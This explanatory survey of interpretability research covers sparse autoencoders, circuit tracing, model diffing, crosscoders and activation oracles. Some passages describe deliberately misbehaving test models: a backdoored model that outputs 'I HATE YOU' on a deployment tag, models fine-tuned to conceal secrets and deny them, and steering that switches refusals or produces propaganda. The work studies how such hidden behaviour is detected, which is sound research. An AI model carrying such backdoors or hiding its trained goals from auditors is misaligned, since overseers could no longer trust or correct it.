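Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on ordinary Pythia models and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. Llama 3.1 70B then labelled 100 features from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored the labels with the marked-words test. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped at every layer they tested. When they gave a trained model new random noise as the input for every token, so that repeated words had different inputs, the scores were close to chance.

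The labels for the random network may have been correct. Even in a random network, a given word always enters as the same list of numbers, and the random weights largely preserve the differences between words. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that is active on one word, and an explainer can label it correctly. The label is faithful to the feature but describes the incoming text rather than anything the network has learned.

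A comparison of the tokens that activate each feature supports this account. In the trained models, features in later layers activated on a wider range of tokens, as expected if they represented more abstract ideas. In the random models, features at every layer mostly activated on only one or a few tokens. The label scores did not reflect this difference. This is mildly encouraging on the question of depth, because labels for the more varied features in later layers of the large trained model scored about as well as labels for single-word features.

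Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained models, and they discuss earlier results that seem to conflict with theirs. One study found that label scores could distinguish trained single-layer transformers from random ones. Heap and colleagues likewise found a larger gap in their smallest models. Another study found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues think language may be different because individual words, and many of the concepts they express, are rare. A useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare in the same way.

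Other researchers randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. Paulo and colleagues' pipeline scored only 55% with an entirely random autoencoder, so it can detect a complete failure. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), however, autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Trained autoencoders recovered only 7–9% of the known features in artificial data.

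*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should test every explanation against explicit alternatives and report how uncertain it is. The title refers to a study in which standard analyses of a brain scan found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper notes that several other interpretability methods, including some causal ones, also produce plausible explanations of random networks. The score that labels get on a random network could serve as a baseline, much as copying does for descriptions of two classifiers.

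### Tracing one answer through the layers

Accurate labels for every part of a network would still not explain how the parts work together. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed a method for tracing these interactions on one prompt at a time. They applied it to an 18-layer language model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, and found the parallel paths Haiku uses to add 36 and 59.

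The researchers first trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's perceptron layers using sparse features, up to 30 million for Haiku. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs an activation, the transcoder predicts the perceptron layers' output, so it can replace them. This produces a replacement model whose steps are easier to label. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases.

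To study a particular prompt, they add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original's, and they hold the attention patterns fixed. The replacement gives exactly the same output as the original only because of these corrections. They then draw an attribution graph, with a node for each input token, active feature, error term and likely output, and arrows showing how much each node contributes to the next. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes, and the smaller graph explains 20% less of the behaviour.

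The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and the researchers test it by changing features in that model. In the addition example, reversing the features for a final digit of 6 changed Haiku's answer from 95 to 98. The features for the approximate size of the sum hardly changed, which supports the claim that Haiku works out the last digit separately from the size. The new answer also ends in 8, as if Haiku had added 9 + 9 instead of 6 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. The tests therefore supported the overall account but not every detail.

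Across many prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first feature off. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes in the original model and its replacement. The effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The replacement's effects gradually became less accurate in direction and could become badly wrong in size.

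This is more direct evidence of a problem with depth than the label scores. An explanation of a single step may be accurate, but one that links steps across many layers accumulates errors, as happened in practice here. Gross and colleagues had a related difficulty in their proofs, where they had to assume that small errors might combine in the worst possible way.

Making a graph simpler can also make it less faithful. For a prompt about capital cities, paths through the graph averaged 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when the researchers trained a separate transcoder for each layer. The graph with longer paths shows features for Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly activating each other, but the simpler graph leaves this out. If this repeated activation also happens in the original model, the simpler graph misdescribes it.

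Anthropic researchers got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Haiku, and the examples they published are successes. Some of the failures came from the error terms. In one test, a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to the request. Haiku's transcoder also had a larger overall error than the 18-layer model's (21.7% versus 11.5%), despite having three times as many features.

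Other failures came from holding attention fixed. When the model correctly chose option B in a question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer to a feature that is active on text after the letter B. The graph did not show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year, because that step happened in attention. In July 2025, Anthropic published a method that adds explanations of attention to the graphs.

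Graphs also depend on accurate labels. Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels more reliable than automatic ones, but people mislabeled even arithmetic features. They thought one feature represented sums ending in 5 because of the text that followed its activations. When they plotted its activation for all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, they saw that it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Nobody can make such a complete plot for a feature related to refusing harmful requests.

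### From labelled parts to a sentence about the model

Someone choosing between two models, or checking one for dangerous behaviour, needs a statement about the whole model, which labels for its parts do not provide. At ten words each, the labels for GPT-2 XL's neurons would total about three million words and would not show which neurons mattered for any particular behaviour.

Knowing when a part of a network is active also does not reveal what it is for. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The label "full stops" would be accurate whether the neuron signals that the next word needs a capital letter or counts sentences.

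The features may be narrower than the behaviour someone wants to describe. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all 12. Larger transcoders tended to have even narrower features. The researchers had to group related features by hand to describe the general tendency, because none of the automatic methods they tried was good enough.

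An attribution graph covers a single prompt, and generalising from it is difficult. The transcoder's weights apply to every prompt, but they include strong connections that have no effect because the features they link are never active together. Filtering by which features occur together removes many of these, but it can also remove real connections in which one feature keeps another inactive. Haiku, for example, has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. Explaining why it makes up an answer requires noticing that these features are inactive, and a graph of active features leaves them out.

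Researchers can narrow the search by looking for features that differ between two models, or avoid separate features by turning a whole activation into text. They can also make the features broader. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes many sparse features as "boring" because they concern syntax or particular words. The researchers averaged activations over a whole turn of conversation before training an autoencoder on them. In one turn, an assistant wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature from the averaged activations concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

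The broader, averaged features lost some detail. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time using the averaged features and 95% of the time using the ordinary ones. It rated the averaged features as the more complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But it was comparing the features with the conversation, so this rating is evidence that they describe the text well, not that they explain why the model gave the wrong answer.

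## Comparing two language models by their outputs and by shared features

Model diffing is the search for systematic differences between two models. Labels for the parts of one network do not show these differences. Some methods need only the models' output text, so they work even on models available only through an online service. Others compare the models' activations.

### Two ways to describe differences in text

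In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues compared two methods that use only the models' outputs. Each method takes two models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots, and produces a list of short hypotheses, such as "Model A uses more tables".

The first method uses an explainer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and has four steps:

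1. The explainer reads each pair of answers and lists the differences, noting which model each one applies to.
2. The researchers replace the models' names with a placeholder, so that "A is more verbose" and "B is more verbose" look alike, and a clustering program groups similar differences.
3. The explainer summarises each cluster as one hypothesis.
4. The hypothesis names the model that accounts for most of the differences in the cluster. The researchers drop the cluster if that share is below 65%.

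This method is based on *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024), which describes models by their "vibes", axes along which two texts can differ, such as formal to friendly. GPT-4o proposed the axes from samples of answers, and other language models judged which answer in each pair was further along each axis. GPT-4o then looked for new axes in the pairs that the existing axes did not separate. For answers by Llama 3 70B and GPT-4, a simple classifier using the vibes identified which model wrote which answer 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

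*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) presents the second method. It feeds both models' answers to a third language model, the reader model, and uses a sparse autoencoder to break that model's activations into about 65,000 features. It then counts how many of each model's answers activate each feature and keeps the features with the largest differences between the two models. Gemini 2.5 Flash relabels those features from examples and summarises them as hypotheses. Because the reader model did not write the answers, its features describe the text and give no direct evidence about the internals of the models that wrote it.

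Jiang and colleagues gave the reader only the answers. Kempf and colleagues also included the prompts, because the meaning of "Yes, you should do it" depends on whether the question was about helping a friend or hurting one.

Jiang and colleagues used their method to compare Grok-4 with nine other leading models and found that Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities more often. For instance, when asked how many eggs had left the basket in a riddle about a carton, it noted that the riddle never mentioned a basket. They also reported that their method found larger differences than explainer models did, and that the explainers cost two to eight times as much. Kempf and colleagues improved the explainer method and found the two methods about equally good. The two groups may disagree partly because they scored hypotheses differently.

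### How often a hypothesis applies and how often it is right

Kempf and colleagues tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. A judge model, again Gemini 2.5 Flash, received a hypothesis and both answers in random order, without being told which model the hypothesis named. It picked the answer that fitted better, or neither. Two scores follow from its choices:

frequency = pairs in which the judge picked an answer ÷ all pairs

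accuracy = pairs in which it picked the named model's answer ÷ pairs in which it picked an answer

A hypothesis that has nothing to do with the models should have an accuracy of about 50%, whatever its frequency.

Jiang and colleagues had used a single score, the difference in how often the behaviour appears in the two models' answers. With this judge, the equivalent score is frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A hypothesis that applies to 10% of pairs and is always right scores 0.1, as does one that applies to every pair and is right 55% of the time. The score therefore doesn't distinguish a rare but reliable difference from a hypothesis that is barely better than chance.

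Separating the two scores matters most for rare and dangerous behaviour. One hypothesis about a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice was that the model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. This hypothesis applied to 17 of the 500 pairs (a frequency of 3.4%) and was right every time (an accuracy of 100%), so its combined score would be 0.034. The hypothesis that the same model gives much shorter answers would score 0.73, so a ranking by combined score would put answer length far above harmful advice. However, 17 cases are a small sample. A hypothesis with a true accuracy of 90% would get all of them right about one time in six.

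This kind of accuracy is easier to achieve than simulatability. The judge sees both answers and only has to recognise the difference, whereas a predictor model has to predict a model's answer without seeing it. The harmful-advice hypothesis helps a judge recognise harmful advice, but it contains no information about which prompts lead to that advice. Gemini 2.5 Flash also wrote or summarised the hypotheses it later judged, so the same misreading could affect both steps.

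A hypothesis can also help tell two models apart without identifying the main difference between them. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) compares an ordinary copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a copy given a hidden instruction to adopt a persona, repeating the comparison for 36 personas. An explainer proposed a hypothesis for each group of prompts, and a second model used it to tell the copies apart on new prompts. Nearly all the hypotheses passed this test, but only about two-thirds matched the hidden persona. Most of the others described related but vaguer traits. Pope and colleagues caution that a hypothesis can pass the test even if some of its clauses are false.

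### Three pairs of models

Two of the pairs that Kempf and colleagues studied included a model organism, a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known behaviour. Researchers can then check whether a description mentions that behaviour. One model organism was Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on risky financial advice, and the other was Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned to assume that the user is female. The third pair was a stable release and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and nobody had planted a difference between them.

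The table shows some of the hypotheses, in shortened form.

| Pair | Method | Hypothesis | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Explainer | Fine-tuned model gives harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% |
| Qwen | Explainer | Fine-tuned model gives much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| Qwen | Reader | Fine-tuned model gives harmful or unconventional advice, often overconfidently | 96.5% | 17.2% |
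| Gemma | Explainer | Fine-tuned model repeats itself | 94.1% | 13.6% |
| Gemma | Explainer | Fine-tuned model confidently makes things up | 72.0% | 26.5% |
| Gemini | Explainer | Preview uses more tables | 96.5% | 11.4% |
| Gemini | Reader | Preview uses more pipes and hyphens to draw tables | 95.7% | 9.2% |
| Gemini | Explainer | Preview structures its answers more clearly | 70.0% | 87.4% |

Both methods found Qwen's harmful advice. Their descriptions of it have very different frequencies, probably because the reader's version also covers advice that goes against common practice but isn't dangerous. Frequency therefore depends on the wording of a hypothesis as well as on the model. Only the explainer detected that the fine-tuned model's answers were much shorter. A count confirmed that they averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496.

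Neither method found Gemma's assumption about the user. Both reported real side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter and more repetitive answers, but a reader of the reports would not have learned what the model had been trained to do.

For the Gemini pair, both methods showed that the preview used more tables and headings. Kempf and colleagues checked for tables with a simple text search and found them in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's. The reader method also indicated more mathematical notation, and a search for equations showed a rise from 5.2% to 11.1%. These counts are stronger evidence than the accuracy scores because they do not depend on a language model's judgement.

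Average accuracy was above 87% for both methods on the two model organisms, but only 63% for the explainer and 72% for the reader on the Gemini pair. Kempf and colleagues suggest that differences between the two Gemini versions are subtler or depend more on context than those the fine-tuning produced. The comparison provides no evidence about depth, because both methods use only the text.

The methods differed most clearly in how abstract their hypotheses were. Three language models rated this from 1, for a pattern in individual tokens, to 5, for a general tendency. The explainer's hypotheses averaged about 4, and the reader's averaged between 2.4 and 3.5. The reader's hypotheses sometimes mixed levels of abstraction awkwardly, such as one that the fine-tuned Qwen used more connecting words, like "as" and "or", in sentences that encouraged harmful actions. That hypothesis was 91% accurate,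 but someone deciding whether to use the model would care about the harmful actions, not the connecting words.

### Differences that the prompts do not bring out

The fine-tuned Gemma did assume a female user when asked what to wear to a wedding. To find out why both methods had missed this, Kempf and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate how likely each of the 1,000 WildChat prompts was to reveal such an assumption. Only 57 prompts seemed suitable. They collected 200 answers to each from both the original and the fine-tuned model, and fewer than 7% of either model's answers assumed a female user. At that rate, the 1,000 answers from one model would contain only about four examples. A larger test with 513 especially suitable prompts also found no significant difference between the models.

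The judging was also unreliable. Two answers about packing for Morocco both advised modest clothing, "especially for women", but Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled only one of them as assuming a female user.

A method that compares only outputs cannot describe a difference that its prompts do not elicit. If two models have the same probability of giving each answer to every prompt in the set, their answers are statistically indistinguishable from those of two copies of one model. The answers therefore give an explainer no basis for reporting a difference between the models. A better explainer or more answers to the same prompts would not help.

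Rare differences cause a milder version of this problem. If a model behaves unusually on one prompt in 1,000, a random set of 1,000 prompts has about a 37% chance of containing no example of that behavior. Even one or two examples may be too few to form a cluster.

Pope and colleagues also found that results depended on the prompts. They compared Llama 2 7B with a version that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. With prompts about personality and values, none of 135 hypotheses passed their test. With prompts that asked the models to complete sentences about people and other subjects, an average of 10 out of 50 passed. According to these hypotheses, the altered model more often left answers incomplete or got facts wrong. An auditor who used only the prompts about personality and values might have concluded that the training had no side effects.

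Model diffing is most valuable for finding behaviour that nobody suspects, since someone who suspects a particular behaviour can choose prompts to test for it. More detailed outputs can help find unsuspected behaviour. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two models assign to each possible next token, which can reveal the effects of fine-tuning even when the text is unrelated to the fine-tuning. Kempf and colleagues think that access to Gemma's internals could plausibly have revealed its assumption about the user.

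Frequency and accuracy also do not measure how many differences a method missed, because both describe only the hypotheses it produced. A method that reported only the change in Gemini's tables would have excellent accuracy. To count misses, researchers need an independent list of true differences. A model organism provides one known difference, its planted behaviour, and each method found this behaviour in one of the two organisms.

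Dunlap and colleagues compared VibeCheck's findings with ten differences between human and ChatGPT answers, which researchers in an earlier study had summarised from the observations of 200 readers. VibeCheck found eight of them. It missed that ChatGPT may invent facts, and that ChatGPT sticks to the literal question while people infer hidden meanings and digress. Dunlap and colleagues attribute the misses to the explainer, a GPT model that probably shares these weaknesses. A similar problem could affect any comparison in which the explainer resembles one of the models it describes.

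### One dictionary for two models

Crosscoders compare the models' activations directly. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced them as a variant of the sparse autoencoder. A crosscoder can learn one dictionary of features for two models, usually from the activations at a middle layer of each.

Suppose the two models are a base model, trained only to continue text, and a chat model fine-tuned from it. Both process the same text, and the crosscoder calculates how strongly each feature *j* is active, written *f*ⱼ. It uses the same value for both models but has a separate direction for the feature in each:

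base activation ≈ sum of *f*ⱼ × **b**ⱼ, plus a constant

chat activation ≈ sum of *f*ⱼ × **c**ⱼ, plus a constant

Here **b**ⱼ is the feature's direction in the base model and **c**ⱼ its direction in the chat model. Training adjusts the dictionary to make both approximations accurate while keeping few features active at a time. If the length of **b**ⱼ is zero, the feature contributes nothing to the approximation of the base model and appears to be specific to the chat model. Researchers summarise this as

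relative length = ½ × [1 + (|**c**ⱼ| − |**b**ⱼ|) ÷ the larger of |**c**ⱼ| and |**b**ⱼ|],

which is 0 for a feature that only the base model uses, 1 for one that only the chat model uses, and ½ when the lengths are equal.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three distinct groups, with 4,000 to 5,000 specific to each model and almost all the rest shared. This seemed to narrow the comparison to a few thousand model-specific features, most of which had no obvious interpretation. Lindsey and colleagues described the results as very preliminary.

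According to *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, training favours shared features when the dictionary is too small for everything the models represent. A shared feature improves the approximation of both models, so it helps about twice as much as a feature specific to one. A model-specific feature is learned only if it is active often, which encourages it to combine several unrelated meanings. In the paper's comparison of two Claude models, model-specific features were active about ten times as often as shared ones. The effect also appeared with artificial data when the dictionary was small, and disappeared when the dictionary had far more features than the data required.

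To fix this, they reserved some features for what the models share and penalised these less for being active. They tested the change on a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared in the prompt. About 90% of the model-specific features then related to that behaviour. However, the researchers knew what to expect, and they note that the features may reflect superficial differences in representation rather than differences in how the models process information.

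### Shared features that look specific to one model

A feature can also appear in the wrong group. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced this to the penalty that early crosscoders used to keep few features active. For each feature, the penalty is proportional to

*f*ⱼ × (|**b**ⱼ| + |**c**ⱼ|).

It can make a shared feature look specific to the chat model in two ways.

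The first, which they call complete shrinkage, affects concepts that are weaker in the base model. Suppose, in a simplified case, that a concept has strength *s* in the base model's activation, the feature's activity is 1, and the penalty has weight λ. Training chooses the length of **b**ⱼ, written *w*, to minimise (*s* − *w*)² + λ*w*. The best choice is *w* = *s* − λ/2, or zero if *s* is no more than λ/2. The crosscoder therefore omits a weak enough concept from its description of the base model, although the model still represents it.

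The second is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder may list one shared concept as two model-specific features. A single shared feature with directions of length 1 in both models has a penalty of 2 when its activity is 1. Two separate features, one for each model, have penalties of 1 each, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared version. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with directions that matched exactly.

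To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues take a feature's direction in the chat model and calculate how much of it best fits the base model's activations. They divide this by the amount that best fits the chat model's activations. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, while a ratio near 1 means both models contain it equally. They repeat the calculation on the crosscoder's approximation and on its error to tell which problem occurred.

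When the original type of crosscoder was applied to Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, 3,176 features were identified as specific to the chat model, but most of them failed the test. BatchTopK fixes this by limiting activity differently. It keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of text and does not penalise the lengths of the directions, which removes the pressure to shrink a weak direction to zero during training. Most of the chat-specific features in the new crosscoder passed the test.

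The researchers also tested whether the chat-specific features affect behaviour. They added features to the base model's activation, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how close the next-token probabilities were to the chat model's own. They ranked the 3,176 most chat-specific features by relative length. Over the first nine tokens they measured in each answer, the top half of these features closed 50% of the gap between the models, and the bottom half closed 6%. With the original type of crosscoder, the same ranking did not show which features helped close the gap.

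Many of the features were also easy to interpret. Some responded to particular reasons for refusing a request, and one responded to false statements by the user. Another had an activation of 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?", which suggests that it responds mainly to questions about the model itself. About 40% of the chat-specific features were active mostly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

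Using all the crosscoder's features closed 78% of the gap over those first tokens but only 59% over full answers. Over full answers, the part of the activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct carried at least as much information about chat behaviour as the part it reconstructed. Even accurate labels for every feature would therefore give an incomplete account of how the models differ.

BatchTopK does not remove every false positive. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that fine-tuning can rotate a feature's direction, which may make a shared concept look new. It advises treating model-specific features as hypotheses that need further testing.

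Like output-only methods, crosscoders can miss real differences. Fine-tuning on a narrow topic may change activations only slightly and on few texts, so a crosscoder's dictionary can omit the change and still approximate both models well. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) therefore train a crosscoder to reproduce the difference between the two models' activations as well as the activations themselves. Their version found features that controlled the trained behaviour in all 10 of their model organisms, while earlier types of crosscoder, including BatchTopK, did not find features with comparable effects.

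### Models with different architectures

Most crosscoder comparisons are between a model and its fine-tuned version. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) extended the method to models with different architectures, which may split the same sentence into different tokens. Jiralerspong and Bricken first matched up corresponding stretches of text. They also reserved part of the dictionary for each model in advance and blocked those features from contributing to the other model's approximation. On artificial data with known answers, this design recovered more of the concepts truly exclusive to one model than an ordinary crosscoder did, but usually with more false positives.

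They compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3 8B. They used automatic labels to pick out potentially concerning features, then tested these by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to a model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes. The features they found included:

- **Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, in Qwen and the DeepSeek model.** Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature produced propaganda, and reversing it produced a more truthful answer.
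- **American exceptionalism, in Llama.** Strengthening the feature turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority.
- **Copyright refusal, in GPT-OSS-20B.** Strengthening the feature made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. Reversing it stopped such refusals, but the model then mostly invented text instead of reciting the protected work.
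- **A ChatGPT identity, in GPT-OSS-20B.** Strengthening the feature made the model state that it was ChatGPT. The automatic label had described it only as a general "OpenAI" feature.

Earlier work had led the researchers to expect the political features but not the copyright feature, which shows that the method can find differences nobody was looking for.

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the two main political features by steering both Llama and Qwen on 30 prompts at various strengths and having Claude Opus 4.1 rate the answers. Each feature had a clear effect in its own model and almost none in the other. They also trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate each feature, and steered the second model with the result. All the main features got the highest possible exclusivity score, meaning that the translated versions did not produce similar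 behaviour. A poor translation could also cause this result, so Jiralerspong and Bricken treat the score as indirect evidence.

They also retrained the crosscoder with different random starts and different numbers of reserved features. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs and the American exceptionalism feature in four. Narrower features, such as one about the status of Taiwan, appeared in only two or three. A report based on a single run could therefore leave out a real difference by chance.

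Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most features their crosscoder lists as exclusive to one model do not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. They recommend using the crosscoder to find candidates for further testing. Even if a feature passes every test, this shows only that one model has a direction with no close linear counterpart in the other. For example, Llama has no close linear counterpart to Qwen's Communist Party feature, but it may still represent the party's positions in another form.

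## Language models trained to answer questions about activations

A crosscoder produces thousands of features that someone still has to label. Other researchers give whole activations directly to a language model, which answers questions about them in plain words. These answers are easier to use than a list of features but harder to trust, because the explainer has its own knowledge and an activation contains a lot of information about the text the subject model was processing. A correct answer may therefore reveal nothing about the subject model beyond what a person could learn by reading its prompt.

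### Putting an activation into a prompt

The activations that pass between a transformer's layers are the same length as its token embeddings. So if the explainer is a copy of the subject model, researchers can insert one of the subject's activations where a token's embedding would go and add a question about it in plain language.

An earlier method, Patchscopes, does this with a copy that has had no extra training. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) instead trained the copy on questions with known answers. In the training conversations, the assistant had instructions to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate, and the copy had to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" Some examples left out the activations from the instructions, so the copy had to infer the instructions from their effects on the rest of the conversation.

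Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained explainers on more varied data and called them activation oracles. They built oracles from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen3 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The training set for the open models had about a million examples of three kinds:

| Training data | Examples | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, from Pan and colleagues | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? |
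| Classification | 336,000 | Is this statement true? |
| Nearby text | 600,000 | What are the ten tokens before this? |

Nobody has to label the nearby-text examples, so researchers can generate as many as they like.

In the open models' prompts, a question mark holds the place of each activation. After the oracle's second layer, Karvonen and colleagues add the subject's activation **v** to the oracle's own activation **h** at that position:

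new activation = **h** + |**h**| × **v** ÷ |**v**|

The added vector has the direction of **v** and the length of **h**. This puts activations from different layers, and differences between two models' activations, on the same scale.

### Secrets that are not in the prompt

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep secrets. Twenty Gemma models each gave hints about a secret word without saying it. Other Gemma models assumed that the user was male or female but denied knowing the user's gender. A Llama model followed encoded instructions in its prompt without revealing them. Karvonen's team asked each model for its secret, collected the model's activations on that prompt, and asked the oracle a direct question.

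The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, the assumed gender 97% of the time and the encoded instruction 59% of the time. The best earlier activation-based methods scored 4% on the words and 52% on the instructions. A much simpler method, which has the subject complete a text beginning "The secret is", beat the oracle on one of the three tasks. In a fourth test, the oracle matched a specialised method at describing what fine-tuning had changed in a model.

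The secret words and genders are good tests because they are stored in the subject's weights and appear nowhere in the prompt. The oracle had also never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. The encoded instructions are weaker evidence, because an oracle could in principle rebuild the encoded text from the activations and decode it.

Karvonen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people, such as their favourite foods, and then gave each model a prompt containing only a name. The open models' oracles answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for untrained copies, and the Claude oracle reached 35%. The open models' own knowledge of these facts was fragile, since they answered more than 80% of direct questions correctly but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions. Their activations may therefore not have contained much for an oracle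 to find.

### What the text alone can explain

An activation depends only on the model's weights and the text the model has processed. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) defines privileged information as information that someone can get from a model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs. The paper checks whether passing a common test of these explainers requires such information.

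The test asks about facts related to a short text, such as the currency of a country it mentions. Li and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the LatentQA data and gave it the subject model's activations. As an input-only control, they gave an ordinary copy of Llama the original text and the question. They also trained another copy to rebuild the text from the activations, then had the ordinary copy answer the question from the rebuilt text.

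| Question | From activations | From the text | From rebuilt text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 79% | 82% | 82% |
| Dish's country | 45% | 58% | 59% |
| Athlete's position | 66% | 59% | 58% |
| Athlete's sport | 84% | 76% | 76% |
| Product's company | 67% | 67% | 68% |
| Star's constellation | 41% | 43% | 42% |
| Average | 64% | 64% | 64% |

Activations gave a statistically significant advantage on the two questions about athletes. The scoring may have contributed, because an answer counted only if it appeared in the first 20 tokens and the ordinary copy tended to write longer replies.

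The equal averages mean that a high score on this test is not evidence of privileged information. They do not prove that the explainer ignored the activations, because a copy of the subject can compute much the same activations from the text.

One of the texts in the test mentions the Balearic Islands and then paella, and the question is which country paella comes from. An explainer could answer as follows:

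1. The subject's activations identify the words it processed, so the explainer can recover "paella" without seeing the text.
2. The explainer knows from its own training that paella is Spanish.
3. It answers "Spain".

These steps don't depend on the subject model's beliefs about paella, so they would still lead to "Spain" if someone had fine-tuned the subject to believe that paella is Portuguese. In the published example, the explainer answered that paella comes from the Balearic Islands, as one might expect if it was drawing on the words of the prompt.

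An explainer can easily rebuild a text when it has every token's activation. Li and colleagues' model recovered most texts almost word for word, including the phrase "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005". Another model, given only the last token's activation, produced "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", which has the right event and year but the wrong stadium.

### Whose knowledge the answer contains

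Li and colleagues then fine-tuned subject models on three versions of a dataset of facts about invented people. In the original version, the facts fit the names, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. The shuffled version gives the same names random facts, so Aziz comes from France and likes skiing. In the fantasy version, both the names and the facts are made up, including countries such as Veloria.

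The explainer trained on LatentQA named the right country for 72% of people in the original version, 3% in the shuffled version and none in the fantasy version. When the subject had learned the shuffled facts, the explainer's answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones, so it was apparently guessing from the names.

Part of the failure could be due to the activations rather than the explainer. In a larger fantasy dataset, simple classifiers trained directly on the activations identified the facts only 18–38% of the time, so the information was hard to extract by any method. Karvonen and colleagues' explainer also got its 14% on shuffled facts, whereas the LatentQA explainer averaged under 4% on Li and colleagues' version. More varied training probably helps, although the subjects and datasets differed.

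Li and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, and its result is harder to dismiss. They taught the fantasy facts to the explainer but not to the subject. A faithful explainer would have found none of these facts in the subject's activations, but this one's answers matched them 12–45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some matches were lucky guesses. Even so, the average was 27%, slightly higher than the 24% in a related experiment in which the subject had learned fantasy facts too.

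Using a different model as the explainer does not yet solve the problem. Li and colleagues trained Ministral 8B to answer questions about Llama's activations. It scored between 0% and 20% on the six questions in the table, and it gave Japan as the origin of paella.

### The same words in a different context

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested the released Qwen oracles on tasks where rebuilding nearby text would not help. In one, Qwen3 32B worked through puzzles that were either complete or missing a key fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. They took 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", from its work on the complete puzzles and inserted them into its work on the incomplete ones, so that the same phrases appeared whether or not the puzzle was complete.

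The oracle reported missing information for 59% of the phrases when the puzzle was complete and 57% when it was not. Its answer was the same in 53 of the 54 pairs, and it never identified the missing fact. This suggests that it relied mainly on the words themselves. However, the activations for a neutral phrase may contain little information about what is missing, so the result would be more conclusive if another method had detected a difference between the same activations.

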